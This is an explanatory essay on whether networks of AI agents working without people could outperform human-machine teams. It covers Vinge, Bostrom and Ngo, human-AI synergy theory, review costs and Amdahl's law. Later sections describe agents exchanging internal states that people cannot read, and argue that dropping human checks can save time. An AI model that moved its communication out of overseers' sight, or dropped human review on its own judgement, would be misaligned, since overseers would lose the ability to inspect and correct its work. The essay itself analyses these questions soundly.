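# Could a network of machines without humans outperform systems that combine humans and machines?

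## What is the machine-to-machine scenario, and who has proposed it?

The machine-to-machine scenario is the hypothesis that, in skilled work, individually capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will coordinate with one another without people, and will do better than people and machines working together. Writers have described parts of this idea since the early 1990s, usually as one of several ways a greater-than-human intelligence could arise. Writers in a rival tradition with older roots expect any such intelligence to include people.

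A doctor might want to find out from published studies whether a common blood-pressure drug also slows memory loss. She could work with an AI assistant, asking it for the relevant trials, noticing that two of them enrolled the same patients, asking a narrower question and writing the conclusion herself. A hospital could also give the task to a group of several people and several AI systems, who share the reading and check each other's work. In the machine-to-machine scenario, the doctor types the question and goes home. One AI system splits the question into parts and hands them to others, which search for trials, extract the numbers, repeat the calculations and look for errors in the draft. The doctor chooses the question and reads the finished report, but every message in between passes from one machine to another.

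Such systems are usually built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and follow instructions. It becomes an agent when it pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine and acting on the results. An orchestrator is the agent that splits up the doctor's question, hands out the parts and combines the results. A machine-only network is a group of agents that divide, do and check work among themselves, with no person taking part while the work runs. A human-machine system is any arrangement in which people and machines both contribute to the result; the doctor with her assistant is a small example. A mixed group has several members, including both people and machines, as the hospital team does.

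Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together. It doesn't require advanced technology. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which works faster than one accountant can, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* treats corporations in general as strong examples. The machine-to-machine scenario depends on the fact that the concept does not require the group's members to be people.

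### Five ways to leave people out

"Without humans" can mean several things, and people who disagree about the scenario often have different ones in mind.

- People can be absent from the working loop, so that nobody supplies a step, a judgement or a correction while the task runs.
- They can be absent from the choice of goals, so that machines decide which tasks are worth doing.
- They can be absent from the training data, so that machines learn from their own trials or from material that other machines produced.
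- They can be absent from the building of the machines, which would require machines to design the models and chips and to run the factories.
- They can be absent from the upkeep, so that machines generate the power, replace broken parts and pay for what they use.

The scenario requires only that no person take part in the working loop. The overnight report on the blood-pressure drug qualifies, even though the doctor set the goal, human researchers ran the trials, the models were trained on human writing, and engineers kept the data center running. Stronger versions add one or more of the other absences, up to a network that would keep running if people disappeared. Evidence for a weak version is not evidence for a strong one. For example, finishing a software project unaided does not show that agents could run a chip factory. The five absences also have no fixed order, since an agent could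 choose its own goals and then hire people to carry out the steps.

### Vinge's networks, with and without people

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, described an early version of this scenario in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four paths to it: individual computers with superhuman intelligence, large networks that develop it, interfaces that tie a person closely to a computer, and biological improvement of the brain.

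The network path in that essay includes people as well as machines. Vinge's phrase is "Large computer networks (and their associated users)", and his example of a group mind already at work was USENET, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped one another there. He also thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building artificial intelligence, because the hardest design problems are already solved in the human brain. He recommended, among other projects, admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments. He came closer to a machine-only network when he wrote that if networking spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", the small computers inside ordinary objects, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly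 wakened".

Fifteen years later, Vinge developed that remark into a separate scenario. His contribution to *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, lists five scenarios, two of them about networks. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces his descriptions of the two, which are worded almost identically. In the Internet Scenario, "humanity, its networks, computers, and databases" become "sufficiently effective to be ...". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the superhuman being is "the network of embedded microprocessors", which doesn't include humanity. Vinge expected that people living through the Internet Scenario could still argue about whether it had happened, since it wouldn't require a separate superhuman actor to appear. He expected Digital Gaia to be harder to deny, because everyday objects would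 begin to behave strangely, and the intelligence behind them would be nothing like a human one.

In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) distinguished the two paths and gave a reason to expect more from the machine side. He wrote that the human part of a combined network is limited to a few billion people, however good the connections are, while the machines and the network have "a lot more headroom". He called Digital Gaia a credible path to the Singularity. But he doubted that machines would ever lose all their weaknesses relative to living things, and suggested that even a superhuman civilization should want ordinary people around as "the all-purpose backup" after a disaster.

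Vinge comes closest to comparing networks with and without humans in his headroom argument, which gives a reason why the machine part of a network could outgrow the human part. But the network would not necessarily do better without the human part, since a small contribution can still be worth having. Digital Gaia is superhuman in the sense that it surpasses people, but Vinge did not compare its performance with that of an equally advanced network that included them.

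### Bostrom and Ngo: collectives of digital minds

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. He also described two other forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A collective superintelligence does best on tasks that split into parts which different members can do at the same time. Adding members or organizing them better can improve it.

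Bostrom didn't specify what the network's members would be. According to *SRG 4*, the same group's notes on an earlier chapter, the candidates for a superintelligent network are connected systems of people "(or something else)", including the Internet as a whole with its human users. But digital members would have some advantages, because their owners could make any number of copies, the copies could have the same goals, and some kinds could share memories directly.

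His threshold also uses a fixed baseline, the minds and organizations of the early twenty-first century. Bostrom remarked that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the age of the early hunter-gatherers. A machine-only network could therefore pass his test if it far outperformed every company and research institute of 2014, and still do worse than a group that combined the same machines with a few good people. Readers of the book raised this issue in the discussion under *SRG 4*. One commenter maintained that organizations of people with ever better AI have no upper limit to their intelligence. Another replied that most of that intelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but held that a machine alone would still have large deficits in some areas, which the human partner would fill.

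*AGIs as collectives* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a collective whose members are all machines. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the broad competence of a person. Ngo argued that even if developers train only one AGI, they will have strong incentives to run many copies of it, because more copies do more useful work. If that work involves producing new knowledge, he argued, it also helps to let the copies share what they learn. He therefore expected to end up with a group of AIs "one way or another", and he called the group a collective AGI. From the point of view of chimpanzees, he wrote, the trouble was that millions of humans built up a shared culture, not that one human was clever enough to take over the world.

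Ngo distinguished this collective from a single AGI with many internal modules, which a developer trains together toward one objective, and from a system of separate AI services, each trained for its own kind of task. The members of a collective AGI are alike, possibly identical at the start, and each is generally intelligent, so any of them can take on different roles. Modules trained together work together more efficiently than separate members do, which is why, in Ngo's view, a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. But a group can change its rules of cooperation far more easily than a brain can change its wiring, and a collective AGI could redesign its own rules.

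A commenter on the essay doubted that there is a real line between one AI and many. To test the clear cases, the commenter proposed cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides still pursue goals. By that test, the agents that wrote the doctor's report are a group if each could keep working when cut off from the rest.

People have little role in Ngo's collective. He asked whether the collective or a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work would be safer. He did not ask whether adding a few people would make the collective more capable. The later "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability first appears across many linked agents that each lack it, does not cover that question either.

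### The rival idea: people as part of the larger mind

Well before Vinge, other writers had imagined a planetary intelligence made of people. H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain" in the 1930s, a constantly updated encyclopedia for everyone, and Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* gave the idea its present name in the early 1980s. Its main theorist since then has been Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. His research group's *Global Brain FAQ* defines the global brain as the network of all people together with the computers and communication links that connect them. This network solves problems and discovers new ideas, and no person, organization or computer controls it. Heylighen's historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, also describes its intelligence as coming from the interactions among the parts, not from any single part.

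Heylighen put this forward as an alternative to the Singularity described by AI theorists. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed a superhuman intelligence that arises as AI improves itself. Heylighen argued that intelligence grows out of a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement, so it cannot arise in a closed system. He concluded that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies. In *Return to Eden?* (2013), he repeated that this intelligence would be spread over all people and artifacts on the Internet, with no single AI system at the center.

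The premise about senses and movement is a strong objection to a computer sealed off from the world, but a weaker one to a machine-only network, which could have its own cameras, instruments and robots. Vinge's Digital Gaia consists almost entirely of such devices. The argument for including people therefore also needs to claim that they supply something sensors and motors do not.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, gave machines a larger role. He expected early AGI systems to join groups of people and more specialized AIs in a global brain, and thought this brain, more than any individual AGI, would become superintelligent. Interest in the thesis has revived since language models arrived. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) argues for it, starting from what the paper calls hyperintelligent AI, and discusses whether a global brain already exists.

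George Zarkadakis reached a similar picture in a HuffPost essay that started from *Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky explained the mind as the product of many simple agents, none of which has a mind of its own. Zarkadakis proposed adding people to this society of agents. His model was crowdsourcing, particularly Galaxy Zoo, in which computers connected 150,000 volunteers to classify galaxies, a job that no one person or team could have done. He thought that if AI made each volunteer more capable and also learned how best to connect them, the result would be a human-machine superintelligence. He expected it would probably emerge soon out of necessity, because human institutions handle financial, political and environmental crises so badly. His system includes people from the outset because the decisions that need improving are theirs, which is a different reason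 from the claim that people make the machines perform better. More recently, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have also argued for a future of mixed human and machine groups.

People can be part of such a system without mattering to its results. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, a short essay on the website of a discussion forum for scientists and writers, predicts that intelligent machines will use people's contributions instead of destroying people, and that people and machines are becoming parts of one immense connected brain. But it also predicts that the distinctive human contribution to that brain will "gradually fade".

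## What would it mean for machines alone to outperform machines with people?

Machines alone outperform machines with people if removing the people improves the result. A simple argument suggests that this cannot happen, because the people can always let the machines do everything. If a hospital's AI systems write better reports on drug trials without help, the staff can stop helping, and the team will then do as well as the machines alone. At its best, a system with people therefore can't do worse than the same system without them, and it does better whenever someone notices a mistake that the machines missed.

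*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) states this argument mathematically. In its model, a decision-maker combines her own information with a machine's recommendation. An ideal decision-maker knows how reliable each source is and how much they overlap, and she can ignore either one, so she always does at least as well as the machine. Machines alone therefore outperform the combination in this model only when people use the machine's advice badly.

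The argument assumes that deferring to the machines takes no time or money and that people know when to do it. But a person who always defers, and adds no delay or expense, no longer takes part in the work. The system is then a machine-only network, so the guarantee is only that this network performs as well as itself. Involving real people means waiting for them, paying them and coordinating with them, and they sometimes overrule a machine that was right. Machines alone can outperform machines with people only because of drawbacks like these.

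### What people cost

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated some of these costs for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as writing legal documents and building spreadsheets. On average, a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times faster. But reviewing a draft took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft falls short, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as it would without the machine. With repeated tries, it goes 1.39 times as fast.

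GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but a better model's drafts would still take time to review. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every draft were good enough to use, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7 times.

Lijo also worked out when checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. If a draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Below that rate, people would save time by not checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, however, someone would first have to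 check 352 drafts and find no errors.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The value of the people in a system is its output with them minus its output without them. Machines alone outperform the combination when this value is negative. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defined three thresholds that fit this measure. They apply to whole sectors of the economy, such as farming or AI research.

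A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce any output without people. Before then, removing the people would end all output. The sector reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. Both losses are measured from the same combined output, so machines alone then produce more than people alone. It reaches supremacy when removing the people raises output. Cotra's example is chess, where a person who defers to the machine on every move can match the machine alone but adds cost.

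Only supremacy means that machines alone outperform machines with people. Suppose people and machines together produce 100 units, machines alone 40 and people alone 30. The sector has passed parity, because removing the machines would reduce output by 70 units, and removing the people would reduce it by 60. But a company that dismissed its people would still lose more than half its output.

In this example the two losses add up to 130%. They would add up to 100% only if the two sides' separate outputs added up to their joint output, which rarely happens. In farming, Cotra notes, removing all the people would cut the harvest by 100%, because tractors don't drive themselves. Removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%. People and farm machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Where people and machines can replace each other, the losses add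 up to less than 100%. If a person and a machine each catch 90 of 100 misprints alone, and catch all 100 together, removing either one reduces the number caught by only 10%.

Information can also be complementary. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and a machine, working from different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, a flag from only one of them would not justify it, but flags from both would. A doctor or a machine that performs poorly alone can therefore still be useful in combination with the other.

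### Augmentation and synergy

Most experiments that combine people with machines cannot measure what the people add, because they never test the machine alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 measured effects of combining people with generative AI. Only 171 came with a result for the AI alone. The rest can show only augmentation, meaning that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the combination to beat the better of the two working alone.

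Augmentation can occur even when the person's value is negative. Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly, a machine 85%, and the two together 75%. Together they score 15 points higher than the person alone but 10 points lower than the machine alone.

A lack of synergy doesn't show that machines alone would do better. If the person scores 85%, the machine 60% and the pair 75%, there is no synergy, but removing the person would lower the score by 15 points. The relevant comparison for a machine-only network is between the pair and the machine alone, which is also the test for synergy when the machine is stronger than the person. Malone argued in an MIT Sloan article that it matters which is stronger because a person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

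### A reviewer who lowers accuracy

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A human reviewer then corrects 40% of the errors, which adds four right answers, and overturns 10% of the right answers, which removes nine. The final score is 90 + 4 − 9 = 85. Although she is four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, she lowers accuracy because the machine gave nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

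To break even, she must spoil no more answers than she fixes. If *r* is the share of right answers she overturns, 90*r* must equal 4, which makes *r* about 4.4%. In general, for a machine with accuracy *a* and a reviewer who corrects a share *c* of its errors, the break-even rate is

*r* = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

When a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors still lowers accuracy if she overturns more than about 0.4% of its right answers. If she overturned 10% of them, accuracy would fall from 99% to 89.5%. So a reviewer can do more harm as the machine improves, even if her behavior stays the same.

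*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven clinical studies that allow the same calculation for real doctors. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with the help of a simulated AI system. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose growths in the bowel from video clips. The doctors in both studies gave their own opinion first, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision.

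| Case | Machine alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Break-even overturn rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, 90% machine | 90% | 40% | 10% | 4.4% | 85% |
| Same reviewer, 99% machine | 99% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% | 89.5% |
| Radiologists, knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 16% | 77% |
| Endoscopists, bowel videos | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 80% |

The radiologists corrected a larger share of the machine's errors than the endoscopists did, but only the endoscopists improved on the machine. The radiologists lost accuracy by rejecting a fifth of the machine's right answers. In nearly all of those cases, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the machine's.

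Which answers a reviewer overrules matters more than how many. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 answers right and two reviewers each change 13 of them. If four of the first reviewer's changes are right, accuracy falls to 85%. If nine of the second's are right, it rises to 95%. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the loss in performance into two parts. One part comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and the rest comes from failing to tell when to follow it. Telling people how accurate the machine is may help with the overall rate, but it won't show them which answers are wrong.

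The rates in these calculations can change for the same reviewer. A machine-only network can also have the same problem as a human-machine system, because AI reviewers can misjudge when to check too. Lijo had one AI model review short financial briefs that other models had drafted. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no errors through when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

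### Formal conditions for synergy

Campagner and colleagues turned this reasoning into general conditions for yes-or-no decisions. They first assume that when the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. Synergy then requires two things:

- When the final decision follows the person against the machine, the person must be right more than half the time.
- When it follows the machine against the person, the machine must be right more than half the time.

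Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. If the machine is more accurate than the person, only the condition on following the person needs checking, because the other always holds. The reviewer of the 90% machine fails that condition, since only four of her 13 changes are right and half would have to be right to break even.

A more general version of the theorem covers final decisions that differ from both the person's and the machine's answers. Corrections must then outweigh the losses from rejecting answers on which both were right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that, with more than two options, the pair can also settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. The reviewer calculation then needs another term, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the number of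 correct answers unchanged.

These conditions state which disagreements between the person and the machine must be resolved correctly, but not how to do it. They also show that knowing how accurate each is alone isn't enough to tell whether combining them produces synergy, because that depends on who is right when they disagree.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a group whose members each give a probability that the answer to a question is yes. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all the cases to which a member gives 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or following the most confident member. They proved that any such rule that never does worse than the group's least accurate member must in effect always follow the same member.

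The one exception is that another member may overrule when completely certain. Even 95% confidence is not enough, because a member who is right in 95% of the cases where they are that confident may be wrong in most of those where the others disagree. A group that can defer freely can therefore guarantee that it matches the machine by always following it, but then the people can contribute only when they are completely certain.

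The theorem concerns the worst case. Every rule that really combines opinions does badly on some set of cases, but it may still do well on most real ones. The theorem also applies to any group that can give calibrated probabilities, including machines that vote among themselves, so it is not an argument for leaving people out.

Peng and colleagues describe two ways around it. The members' errors can be independent, or the group can learn from past cases who tends to be right when they disagree. They relate the second to results in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022), which they summarize as saying that each side must have the advantage in some cases. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent human and machine judgements. Researchers understand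 much less about when it arises if people work with the machine's output themselves.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that most of this theory deals with one person and one machine. A network also needs rules for who sees whose work, in what order, and who makes the final decision, and the two-party conditions don't provide them.

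Amin and colleagues' model gives one reason to expect that machines alone will come to outperform machines with people. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and a machine flags it because of the same test. If she treats the flag as independent confirmation, she counts the test twice. In the model, overlap is the share of the machine's information that she already has. When her own information is as strong as the background knowledge she starts from and the overlap is 45%, the machine does better without her once its information is about 1.5 times as precise as hers. With an overlap of 67%, the threshold falls to about 1.1 times. If machines keep improving and people keep double counting, machines alone will eventually do better. But this depends on people not learning to stop, and a display that separates new evidence from what the person already has could delay it.

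### Choices that decide a comparison

A comparison must first specify which human-machine system it uses. The free-deferral argument concerns the best possible system, while most experiments test an ordinary one, often with people who are new to the machine. A machine-only network might outperform the typical mixed group in a field and still do worse than the best one.

The two sides also need equal resources, which can mean equal money or equal time. On the GDPval figures, the $86 for one expert review would pay for more than a hundred further GPT-5 drafts, so a fair test at equal cost would let the machines spend that money on more attempts or more checking. A one-hour deadline would rule out the 109-minute review. If neither time nor money is limited, adding the reviewer helps as long as she fixes more than she makes worse.

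Average accuracy treats all errors as equal. The reviewer who lowers a machine's score from 90 to 85 fixes four errors and creates nine, so she still reduces total harm if an error she fixes does more than 2.25 times as much harm as one she creates. A hospital might accept nine unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid four missed cancers. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and cost leave out catastrophic mistakes. When experts looked again at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

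Someone also has to decide which result is better. In GDPval, experts compared pieces of work without being told who had made them, though they may have recognized some models by their writing style. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so a narrow win could reverse with different judges. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on a common statistical scale doesn't make gains in them equally useful.

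People can also contribute before a machine starts work. GDPval's tasks came with full instructions from experienced professionals. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. With the full instructions, it worked without human help during the task, but its result depended partly on what a person had already written.

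## What could a network gain by leaving people out?

Agents are software, so they can work quickly, run overnight, be copied and exchange long messages in seconds. A human-machine system contains the same software and gets many of the same benefits. The case for leaving people out therefore depends on how much of each advantage would be lost if they took part.

### Speed and working hours

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about eight and a half times as fast. That figure excludes the tasks the agents failed, which someone would have to do again.

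An agent can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person with a 40-hour job works less than a quarter of them. Finding the right person takes time too. In *Tendem* (2026), a platform that combines AI with human experts compared itself with Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Connecting a job to a person took a median of 2.6 hours on the platform and 4.6 hours on Upwork. The whole job took a median of 16.5 hours on the platform and 35 hours on Upwork. An AI agent working alone was much faster and cheaper than either, but many of its results failed to meet the requirements.

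An agent that can work day and night still has to wait for things it can't speed up. The doctor's report on the blood-pressure drug can be ready by morning because the trials are already over, but a new trial would take years whether people or machines ran it.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people must do a share *h* of the original working time, and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

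1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If a project used to take 100 hours of work and people must still do five of them, machines that are 100 times faster can finish the other 95 in 57 minutes. The project then takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster than before. Even infinitely fast machines couldn't make it more than 20 times faster, because the five human hours would remain. But if the machines also did those five hours of work, the project would take one hour. Handing over the last 5% of the work makes the project almost six times as fast, so a network with no people could be much faster than one with very few.

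The law concerns how long one project takes, but a company may care more about how many it finishes in a year. Agents can start a second project while the first waits for a reviewer, and the company can hire more reviewers. The wait matters most when nothing else can proceed until the result arrives, or when a late answer is worthless. Machine-only networks face the same limit, since removing the people saves no time if a laboratory experiment takes up the five hours.

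Suppose the five human hours are spent checking, and the check finds a serious error in one project out of ten. If the machines could detect the error themselves and redo the project in an hour, dropping the check would save five hours per project and lose an average of six minutes. If the error reached a customer and took 100 hours to fix, the average loss would be ten hours, twice the saving. Removing the human step can therefore save time where machines can detect and undo errors, as well as where errors are rare, as in Lijo's calculation.

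### Cost per task

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports that people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cost $0.94 and $2.39. The expert review that Patwardhan and colleagues priced at $86 was for a different set of tasks, but it would cost 36 times as much as the more expensive agent's attempt. A person who only checks the work can therefore account for most of the cost.

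Machines can also be expensive on difficult tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord (2025) estimated what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He used data from METR, an organization that measures the length of software tasks agents can complete. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, while a human engineer cost $120. But OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks so long that it failed half of them. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising as models took on longer tasks. He also warned that METR had estimated prices for OpenAI's models based on those of an older model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

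Those models are now out of date, but the best results still cost far more than good ones. In November 2026, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* scored 65 and took $26.54 and 41.5 minutes per benchmark task. The next model scored 62 and took $4.00 and 14.1 minutes. A model that scored 57 cost $1.01 per task. The leaderboard has no human results, so it can't show when a person would be cheaper.

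### Copying and shared learning

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run another copy. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model with about eight billion of these numbers, takes up about 16 gigabytes. Sending it over a 300-megabit Wi-Fi link would take about seven minutes, and the copy would have everything the original learned in training. A new employee may need years to learn what an experienced colleague knows. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined Google with a million copies of its best engineers, and whole teams that a company could copy once they had proved themselves.

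Each copy of an agent needs computing power to run, so hardware replaces talent as the scarce resource. Copies tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so they are worse at checking one another than a million different engineers would be. A human-machine system can copy its agents just as easily, but it can't copy the person who answers their questions, so that person becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows.

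Copies can also pass on what they learn on the job. They can write it in a shared file, or a developer can train all of them on every copy's records. Patel's example is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers.

In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a small study of how well one model can use what another knows. They split the evidence for each question between two models, and one sent the other either a text message or some of its internal calculations. Sending the calculations worked better than sending text in all 14 tests, by an average of 6.41 percentage points. But in seven of the 14, one of the models did better alone, with only its half of the evidence. The models were small, and better ones may combine evidence more reliably. The receiving model's gain also lasted only for that question. Making it permanent would require further training,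 which can damage other skills.

### How fast information passes between members

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in and act on about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. In the game Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of one thing out of about a million, and identifying that thing takes 20 bits. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so an expert typist who types two five-letter words a second conveys about 10 bits a second.

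According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode. A token is a piece of text that averages about four characters in English, or roughly four bits by the same rule.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Thinking of something in Twenty Questions | 10 or less |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Listening to a spoken presentation | 13 |
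| Reading | 28–45 |
| Claude Opus 5 writing | about 210 |
| Claude Opus 5 writing in fast mode | about 530 |

The human figures depend on how the bits are counted. Zheng and Meister also cite a study of 17 languages that put speech at 39 bits a second, three times the figure for a presentation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit estimate contested and puts deliberate human thought at tens of bits a second. Even if a person thinks at 50 bits a second, one copy of Claude Opus 5 would write four times as fast. A person could read only about 2% of what ten copies write at normal speed.

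Machines can also communicate without writing text. As a language model reads, it calculates lists of numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them to use when processing later tokens. To send a text message, it has to turn its results into words one token at a time, and the receiving model must then calculate its own keys and values from those words. The sender can instead pass the stored numbers directly. In Qwen 3 8B, they take up about 1.2 million bits per token, though most of those bits are redundant.

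In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) compared agents that send each other text with agents that pass internal states. Three agents each read different Wikipedia pages and sent messages to a fourth, which answered questions such as how high the highest points of the five largest US states are. With Qwen 3 8B and text messages, the group got 40.7% of the questions right and took a median of 612 seconds. When the agents passed internal states, it got 55.3% right in 192 seconds. Across four families of small models, passing internal states raised accuracy by 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points, and the groups finished 1.3 to 8 times as fast.

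The Qwen group couldn't pass everything, because the full states of three agents left the fourth no room to answer. Rossi and colleagues therefore used the question to select which parts to send. When they used an unrelated question instead, accuracy fell from 46% to 23% in one test.

Other methods have produced similar gains. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reported that its method gave better answers than text did, 8.5 times as fast, when two models had read different material. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) beat text in 33 of 36 such comparisons. With a method from *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026), the receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

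But a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. An earlier method called Cache-to-Cache had raised accuracy on a science test by 15.44 points, and replacing the messages lowered accuracy by only 0.42 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the trained connection between the two models rather than from what the sender had worked out.

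In Wu and colleagues' own method, the sender drafts an answer and passes the receiver the states it formed while writing. On a test of general knowledge, a very small receiver scored 37% alone, 36% with the wrong message and 78% with the right one. It scored 72% when it got the same draft as text. The message clearly mattered here, but the sender still has to write the draft, so the method loses much of the time that other methods save.

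People can't read these internal states. A network that uses them must leave people out of the exchange or take time to turn the messages into text, so including a person would partly cancel the advantage. Patel expects copies to communicate this way with almost no misunderstanding. But in a footnote he considers the possibility that machines may do better with separate tokens, because compressing a thought forces the sender to find what matters in it.

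### Automated trading

Financial markets already contain a kind of machine-only network. Unlike the agents that wrote the doctor's report, trading programs compete with one another, and many follow fairly simple rules. But they respond to one another in thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to take part.

Speed has made trading cheaper. A program that can change its offers quickly is less likely to trade at an outdated price, so it can offer to buy and sell at prices that are closer together. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003 and found that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large stocks.

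Speed also brought a new kind of failure. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson and colleagues, 2013) reported 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in danger. Extreme events became much more common at timescales too short for people to react. Johnson and colleagues explained this with a model in which many programs crowd into the same few strategies, but their price data didn't identify which programs had traded.

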